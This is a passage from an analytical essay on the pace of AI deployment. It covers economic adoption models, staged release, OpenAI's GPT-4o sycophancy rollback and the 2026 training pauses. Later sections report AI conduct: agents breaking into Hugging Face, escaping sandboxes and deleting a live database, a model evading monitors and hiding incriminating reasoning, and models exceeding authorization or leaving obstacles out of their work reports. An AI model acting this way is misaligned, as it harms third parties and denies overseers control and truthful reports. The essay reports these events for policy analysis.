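The dilemma is less severe for models than for a road network, because a developer can change a model on its own servers overnight. Builders can also make withdrawal easier by keeping the old procedure in working order, or by designing a product so that it can run on another company's model. Both measures cost money even when nothing is wrong, so a company in a hurry is likely to leave them out.

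Collingridge's dilemma leaves open how fast to deploy. If people can discover harms by waiting and testing, they should wait while the technology is still easy to change, but waiting achieves little if harms appear only in use. Economists have modeled both cases.

### When time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly a whole economy should adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. The two MIT economists make these assumptions:

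- The economy has many sectors. Each uses either an old technology, of quality $Q_O$, or a new one, of quality $Q_N$. Quality grows at the rates $g_O$ and $g_N$, and the new technology improves faster.
- The new technology may be dangerous. Society's belief that it is dangerous, as a probability, is $\mu$. If it is, a disaster comes at a random time, with a chance of $\lambda$ a year.
- Once the disaster has come, the technology does damage of $\delta_i Q_N$ a year in any sector $i$ that is using it. With probability $\eta$, such a sector cannot switch back.
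- The damage in every sector is at least as large as the new technology's output there, so sectors that can switch back should do so.

Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none will come. The belief therefore falls over time:

$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

Before any disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O \;>\; \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i-\alpha)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

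Here $\alpha$ is how productive the new technology is in the sector, and $\rho$ is the rate at which society discounts the future. The left side is what the sector gains this year by using the new technology. On the right, $\mu\lambda\eta$ is the chance per year that a disaster happens and the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the value of what the sector would then lose, including both the old technology's output and the continuing net damage. As $\mu$ falls and the new technology improves, the gain exceeds the expected loss in one sector after another, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

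In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, society starts with a 20% belief in a disaster, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Putting these values into the rule gives the following shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology:

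| Years without a disaster | Belief in a disaster | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

Adoption is slow at first and then accelerates. After the early years, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities. The other is that when growth is close to the discount rate, most of the technology's value lies in the distant future. A few years' delay then loses little of that value, while being stuck with a disastrous technology loses a great deal.

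This result holds only if the damages are large. In sectors where the technology's output exceeds the damage even after a disaster, faster improvement should lead to faster, though still gradual, adoption.

Companies in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which might be profitable for the platforms and disastrous for democracy. A tax on use could correct this if the government knew how much of the damage in each sector falls on others. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

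The 40 to 60 years in the example is not a forecast. The initial 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the values are hugely uncertain. In the model, a disaster is also a single event that everyone recognises. Many faults in embedded applications are smaller and harder to see, so a year without news of biased hiring is weak evidence that no hiring tool is biased.

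### When use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that society learns at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They do so for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, rejects that assumption. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, uses a model with two periods. AI brings a benefit $b$ for each unit of adoption and may also do damage $d$, which is larger than $b$. The planner's initial belief that it does damage is $\mu$. If the damage is real, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the level of adoption, $x$, which runs from 0 to 1. If nobody discovers damage, the planner's belief falls to

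$$\mu' = \frac{\mu(1-x)}{\mu(1-x)+(1-\mu)}.$$

Gans translates the opposing assumption into the same form:

$$\mu' = \frac{\mu(1-\lambda)}{\mu(1-\lambda)+(1-\mu)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the fixed chance that a laboratory discovers the damage. The two economic models disagree mainly because of this one substitution. With $x$ in the formula, a planner who adopts nothing learns nothing. With $\lambda$, the planner learns just as much by waiting.

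Suppose first that people can reverse adoption. A planner who expects to learn nothing should adopt only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage, or $\mu < b/d$. With learning from use, full adoption in the first period is worthwhile if

$$b - \mu d + \beta(1-\mu)b > 0, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \mu < \frac{(1+\beta)b}{d+\beta b},$$

where $\beta$ is the value today of a benefit one period later. (The manuscript prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its own inequality gives a plus.) This limit is higher than $b/d$, so a moderately pessimistic planner should accept an expected loss now in order to find out whether the technology is safe.

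Invented numbers show how much then depends on laboratories. Let the benefit be 1, the damage 4, the belief in damage 28% and $\beta$ 0.9. Full adoption has an expected loss of $0.28 \times 4 - 1 = 0.12$ in the first period. But it reveals the truth, and with a chance of 72% the technology is safe and brings a benefit in the second period. The plan is worth

$$-0.12 + 0.9 \times 0.72 \approx 0.53.$$

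The planner could instead wait one period while a laboratory tests the technology. With these numbers, waiting is worth $0.9 \times (0.84\lambda - 0.12)$. This exceeds 0.53 only if the laboratory would detect real damage more than about 84% of the time.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner can no longer escape damage discovered in use. The best plan for learning from use is then to adopt at a level of about 42%, which is worth only about 0.03. Waiting is better even if the laboratory would discover real damage as little as 18% of the time.

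The right speed of deployment therefore depends on how good the tests are, how easily people can withdraw the technology, and how they learn. An airline's assistant that issues refunds is close to the reversible case if the airline can hold and cancel them. An agent that sends messages or publishes photographs is closer to the irreversible case, since nobody can take back what strangers have read or copied.

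Gans is right that some harms are hard to find in a laboratory. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument, gives the costs of misinformation and disruption to education as examples. Another example is X users copying one another's requests to Grok, which depended on many users seeing one another's posts. But laboratories can find other faults, such as vulnerability to hidden instructions, well before release. And some harms stay hidden even in heavy use. For example, every employer that shares a screening tool may reject the same good applicant. Wider adoption would then increase the damage without revealing it, unless someone compared the employers' decisions.

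The model also sets the adoption needed for learning too high, giving a 1% trial only a 1% chance of revealing real damage. For a product with ten million conversations a month, a 1% trial produces 100,000 conversations, enough to reveal all but rare failures. Gans's practical advice takes account of this in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, which recommends more small-scale experiments, while damage can still be limited, rather than a pause in development. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a similar approach, in which a regulator first chooses between immediate release and a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to release the algorithm publicly or withdraw it.

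### A limit on speed

Each of these models includes only one way of learning, though people learn in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model where information depends on both the scale of a technology and the time that has passed. For example, a side effect may appear only after many people have used a product and enough months have passed. Neither a large, sudden release nor a long test on a few people would reveal it.

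Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a company that decides how quickly to scale up a technology and cannot scale it down again. The company knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, but it gains disproportionately from success or bears too little of the harm. They ask which policy gives the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants.

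One proposal is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on scale that the regulator revises as information arrives. In each period, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows at the time. The company pays nothing up to the cap and faces an infinite penalty beyond it, which amounts to a ban.

A cap on the speed of deployment works because the company would otherwise tend to go too fast. If the company chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something discouraging, and society benefits from its caution. If it has learned something encouraging and wants to go faster, the regulator cannot tell whether the request reflects that information or greed, so the cap stays. Society sometimes loses benefits this way, but it never does worse than if the regulator had controlled the technology using its own information.

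Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway through. If the regulator did have a reason to abandon the policy, a company might expand quickly in the hope that the regulator would give in.

In an extension, a dangerous technology can become safe over time as people develop remedies, but remedies come no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology is already in wide use. Waiting then gives people time to correct faults as well as learn about them. This closely fits the correction sequence, since a fix must reach more products when the fault is more widespread.

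The proof does not show how high the cap should be. A regulator would also have to decide how to measure scale. It could use the number of users, the number of tasks or the amount of money an agent can move, and these can grow at very different rates.

### Four kinds of speed

Arguments about whether AI is moving too fast often combine several kinds of speed, which affect correction in different ways:

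| What speeds up | Example at an airline | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A new model can handle a whole complaint instead of one question | Changes how often failures occur and how much each can do |
| Release | The developer brings out a new model every two months | Leaves less time to study each model |
| Adoption | The assistant handles more conversations each week | Raises the number of failures before a fix |
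| Granted autonomy | The airline raises the refund cap or drops an approval step | Raises the cost of a failure and makes it harder to notice |

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. These gains affect people only after a developer releases a model and somebody uses it.

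Epoch AI also counted how often a new model took first place on the index. GPT-4 led for 352 days. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, to June 2026, there were 17 leading models, including Claude 3 Opus, and they led for a median of about seven weeks. These figures cover the whole industry, and a builder that uses OpenAI's models doesn't change its product whenever Anthropic takes the lead. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and says that a stricter rule would moderately lengthen some of the leads. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the steps between leaders have become faster but smaller. Small steps may be easier to absorb, though a small rise in an average score can hide a large change in one product, as Nubank found with its candidate model.

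Competition also puts pressure on developers to shorten testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had six months to test GPT-4 but only days to test OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that some testers had less than a week, and quotes one who called this reckless. The Financial Times based its report on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

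All three articles summarise the same report, so they count as one piece of evidence, about one company a year and a half ago. Software that runs and grades tests can also fit more of them into a shorter period. But the sources described less thorough testing and fewer resources as well as less time, and people still have to judge the results that software cannot. OpenAI has since paused work on some models over safety, so the pace has sometimes slowed too.

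### Fast sign-ups and slow adoption

How fast adoption appears depends on what one counts. Gans cites a report that ChatGPT reached 100 million users two months after its launch, faster than any earlier technology. By contrast, the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that about 18% of firms were using AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, the share would double in about 28 months. In the illustrative model above, this growth would produce about 62 failures in 60 days, compared with 60 if there were no growth.

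Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and adopting those products, and argue that adoption can be no faster than people and organisations can change how they work. They expect it to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, society has years to notice and correct faults before most important work depends on models.

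*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the cases for fast and slow adoption. In the slow case, regulatory approval, worries about liability, the difficulty of reorganising a company and the need for infrastructure all delay adoption, however capable the models are. On this view, user sign-ups are a misleading measure because what matters is how deeply a technology has entered the economy. Electricity, for example, took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity.

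However, unlike electricity, advanced systems might adapt themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that hold up their own deployment. Even partial automation of office work might speed up the adoption of more automation. This remains largely a forecast, but faster deployment could make control harder. The months that a company spends on legal review and staff training also give it time to discover faults, and it would lose that time if an agent installed itself in a week.

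The Census figures are inconclusive because they count a firm once, whether one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters or an agent issues every refund. They also average over the whole economy, while a fault spreads through particular products. A company that already has millions of users can add a model to an existing service and avoid most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. X did this with Grok, and slow adoption by the average firm did not protect the people whose photographs Grok edited.

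The release of agents is better documented than their use. The release dates that Staufer and colleagues collected show how quickly developers offered more autonomy, but not how quickly customers accepted it.

Granted autonomy is the hardest of the four to measure, because it can change without any new model, customer or purchase. An airline may process the same number of refunds every day for a year, then raise the assistant's cap per refund from $200 to $5,000 in one afternoon. If use doubles every 30 days and correction takes 60 days, the 130 wrong refunds in the illustrative model could cost up to $26,000 under the old cap and up to $650,000 under the new one.

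## Staged release, early release and pauses

A developer can limit how quickly people come to depend on a new model by controlling who gets access to it and how much they get. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the options into six levels, based on releases from 2018 to 2022. They differ in what outsiders receive and in whether the developer can later take it back:

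| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to withdraw |
| Staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 in 2019 | It depends on the stage |
| Hosted | A website or app on the developer's servers | Midjourney's image generator | Yes |
| API | A connection for their own software | GPT-3 | Yes, but products built on it stop working |
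| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

A closed release concentrates power in a few large companies, and outsiders cannot check their claims. An open release lets anyone study the model, but users can disable the safety filters and the developer can hardly track misuse.

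*Staged release* means widening access in steps, with checks between them. It fits awkwardly among the six levels because it is a way of moving through the others. A developer can also lose control of the process. Stability AI planned to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

Solaiman's levels describe access to a model but do not specify what the model can do in a product. Two builders with the same API access could connect the model to a help page or to a payment system, so each builder also needs stages for its own product. An airline could first let its refund assistant only propose refunds, then let it pay up to $50 each to 100 customers, and raise both limits later. The most the airline could lose in the second stage is 100 × $50 = $5,000, which it can calculate without knowing how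 often the assistant is wrong. Raising the limits to 10,000 customers and $5,000 each would increase the maximum loss to $50 million.

### GPT-2, released over nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November.

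*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in the meantime. OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger models or permission to study them. Cornell examined how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, the Middlebury Institute studied use by terrorists, and the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting the model's text. OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation campaigns before.

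OpenAI found people discussing misuse on those forums, but no direct misuse. It thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the discussions, which had declined by mid-May. Nobody appeared to be writing code for spam or phishing. However, OpenAI could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing, and it knew several governments had experimented with the model.

This outcome fits two explanations equally well. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. We cannot tell from the nine months which is right, because no second GPT-2 was released all at once for comparison.

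The episode does show that one developer acting alone can gain only a little time. Students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published a similar model, partly to prove that others could. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy was no longer workable, since motivated people could reproduce the results anyway.

OpenAI also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, with outside audits between stages. An auditor who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish embarrassing results, and a board would remove that worry.

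### The argument for releasing early and often

OpenAI later made gradual release a general policy, often called *iterative deployment*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to understand the technology and write rules for it while the stakes are still fairly low. In 2019, OpenAI had already hoped the public would learn from GPT-2 that it was "prudent to mistrust everything they read a little more".

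A second part of the argument is that laboratories cannot find every fault. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that for subtle issues "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". Gans's model, in the previous section, formalizes this claim.

Third, holding a model back makes the next release a bigger jump. In a recent small-scale example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In a test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, GPT-6 Astra got its own code to run in 31.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Defenders outside the company faced that increase all at once. But it came only about ten weeks after the previous release, and releasing 6.1 would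 have given attackers part of the increase sooner.

### The argument against

People who use an early release take part in a test, usually without agreeing to it. Bystanders have even less say. The women whose photographs Grok edited and the rental firms that lost their bookings at PocketOS learned about the faults when they were harmed.

Iterative deployment also needs time between steps, and competition shortens that time. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, from the smallest version to the largest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations and then to all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A few days can be enough to find a crash or an obvious loophole, but not to find out whether an employer's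 screening tool is rejecting the wrong people.

Releasing a model early, while the stakes are low, does not help with harms that nobody can undo. A developer can learn from a leaked photograph or a published set of weights, but the lesson can only help prevent later harms.

These disagreements are partly about facts. The case for early release gets stronger each time users find a serious fault that reasonable testing could not have found, the harm is small, and the developer fixes the fault before releasing something more powerful. The case for waiting gets stronger when a tester had already noticed the fault, a simple test would have caught it, or the developer moved to the next stage without using what it had learned. Developers rarely publish how often a check between stages has changed a release, though that information would help resolve some of these disagreements.

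### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had become *sycophantic*. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI later published an unusually detailed account:

1. On Thursday 24 April it began to roll out the update, and by Friday all users had it.
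2. Over the next two days staff watched early use and read feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving.
3. Late on Sunday night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the effect.
4. On Monday they started to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours.

The whole episode lasted about five days, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

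The fault came from several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before release. The new model did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because of the good test results, which it has since called the wrong decision.

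The small trial was a stage in a staged release, and it failed for a reason that more users would not have fixed. Suppose a trial covers $n$ conversations, the fault appears in a share $p$ of them, and a user who meets it reports it with probability $d$. The chance of at least one report is

$$1-(1-pd)^n.$$

In a trial of 100,000 conversations, a fault that occurs once in every thousand would appear about 100 times. The developer is almost certain to hear about it if a tenth of the affected users complain, but the chance falls to about 1% if only one in ten thousand does. When the fault was sycophancy, many affected users liked it and gave a thumbs-up, so the fault registered as a success in the trial.

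Supporters of early release can point out that public use exposed the problem within days and that OpenAI corrected it quickly. I think the case counts somewhat more against early release, because OpenAI had already described this fault in writing, which makes it a poor example of one that only the public could find. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own Model Spec has a section against sycophancy. OpenAI had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its testers had noticed something. It added a test for sycophancy to its release process right afterwards.

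OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers look good, and to add an early trial for users who want to give feedback.

### Why other products are harder to restore

GPT-4o in ChatGPT was close to the easiest possible case. One company owned the model, the system prompt and the app, and it still had the previous version ready to run. The output was text, so restoring the old model stopped the fault everywhere at once. (It did not, of course, take back any advice that people had already followed.)

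When the same model runs inside other companies' products, the developer can still switch versions on its own servers, but returning to an earlier version can disrupt those companies' prompts and fine-tuning, just as a new release can. Their other software may also depend on the newer model's answer format. The airline would have to retest its refund assistant before trusting it with payments, and its customers would have to wait if it could not finish within 24 hours.

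The faulty model may also have left incorrect records. If it marked 300 valid claims as fraudulent over a weekend, they remain marked after the rollback, and somebody has to find and correct them.

A safeguard can affect an embedded application in a similar way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a monitor that stops GPT-6 Astra when it seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be asked to review the action and can then continue. Through the API, the task stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work, so a builder needs a plan for tasks that end halfway, such as a refund that the assistant has approved but not recorded.

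### Rules for pausing

Before 2026, several developers had promised to halt development if a dangerous capability appeared before they had protections against it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these commitments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI must not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. An internal group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

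In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to pause development when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every developer adopts the same exception, at most the leading developer will be committed to pausing.

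### The pauses of 2026

The pauses that followed came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. News reports often described them simply as pauses in AI, but the companies stopped different things:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Tool access: research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | From July, with runs returning one by one | Public products |
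| Training: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in summer | Other research and products |
| Training: the largest planned run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and tests |
| Release: GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities for most users | From its launch on 3 September | The rest of the model |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Public products |
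| Release: GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld in late September | GPT-6 Astra |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error with rewards. OpenAI stopped this training because agents can run code during training and tests, and may look for ways out of their environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company used the two-week pause to strengthen the isolation of its research computers and extend monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued.

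None of these measures paused adoption, so airlines, banks and software companies could connect existing models to as many new tools as before. A pause in training protects organisations that an unreleased model might attack, but it does not protect customers from harm by models already on sale. To reduce that harm, a developer would have to restrict tools or withdraw a model, or builders would have to slow their own adoption.

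Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then it had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

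Both companies also built software to make small pauses routine. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Anthropic's version blocks an apparent escape attempt and ends the task at once, according to Fortune (2026). A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face attack, which went on for days, but not the PocketOS deletion.

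### Limited access to Astra

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later but gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced cybersecurity abilities. A programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, would follow.

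This was a staged release by capability, and the staging lasted longer than the few days between the first organisations and the general public getting access. It also depends on the model and its filters recognising forbidden requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra itself refused 91.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters must catch those that Astra doesn't refuse.

Monitoring had also become a weaker protection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, so this may matter little now, but a developer that releases a model early because it can monitor for problems needs that monitoring to keep working.

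### "Pacing" and its opponents

By August the leading developers had signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios considered "pacing" a milder word than "pausing" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would match it.

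A company can take the first step alone, but not the other two. Those address the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise in February, because a company can wait without falling behind its competitors if they wait too.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He therefore objected more to coordination than to delay. Letting each company decide separately works if it alone bears the consequences of its mistakes, but Australia's government and Hugging Face bore some of the consequences of OpenAI's mistakes.

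The Associated Press reported on 29 September that President Trump opposed restrictions more broadly and vowed never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors.

### After the pauses

OpenAI's second training pause began when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It ended after 11 days, on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's finding that agents could escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired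 the flaws and cut its training off from the internet.

The pause was useful, at least for finding weaknesses, but it is less clear whether it was long enough. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

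OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of each large training run before continuing it. A *safety case*, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI may not allow the same rigour as those fields.

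OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. It said the model had fallen short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). By blocking the release over the model's behaviour, OpenAI did what it had promised after the GPT-4o episode.

Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, nearly two months later. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests and acknowledged that this made the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. Infobae reports that the safety tests also found that GPT-6.2 more often left obstacles it had met out of reports on its work. This resembles one of the two reasons OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have judged the new fault to be milder, but it released the model before finding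 the cause, which it says it is investigating.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the next day, says the company is still pacing development. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. These reviews also divide the release into stages, although the public sees only the last one.

### What the law requires

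OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to pause and when to resume. Binding rules mostly require documents, tests and reports, and they differ in whether they reach the builder:

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires at deployment | Incident reports | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers | Testing, and measures against serious risks | To the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | August 2025 |
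| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Builders and operators | Risk management, records and human oversight | From builders, usually within 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Developers of the largest models | A published report on each new model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers | A published safety framework | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |

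The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which matter most for embedded applications. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the AI Act, the company that sells a hiring tool under its own name is the "provider" and the employer that uses it is the "deployer". The deployer must have competent people oversee the tool and must tell applicants that it helps to make decisions about them. For most hiring tools, the provider may check its own compliance without an outside audit.

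A refund assistant is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties would not apply to the airline. The Act does require builders of systems that talk to people to make clear that the systems are AI, unless this is obvious.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with the Californian act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It notes that some legal duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not use a computing threshold. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it doesn't account for which tools a builder connects to the model.

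California's act does not require developers to hire outside auditors, though they must publish how they use outside assessors. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An agent's deletion of a company's live database, as happened at PocketOS, would not normally qualify, and neither the builder nor the customer has a duty to report under the act.
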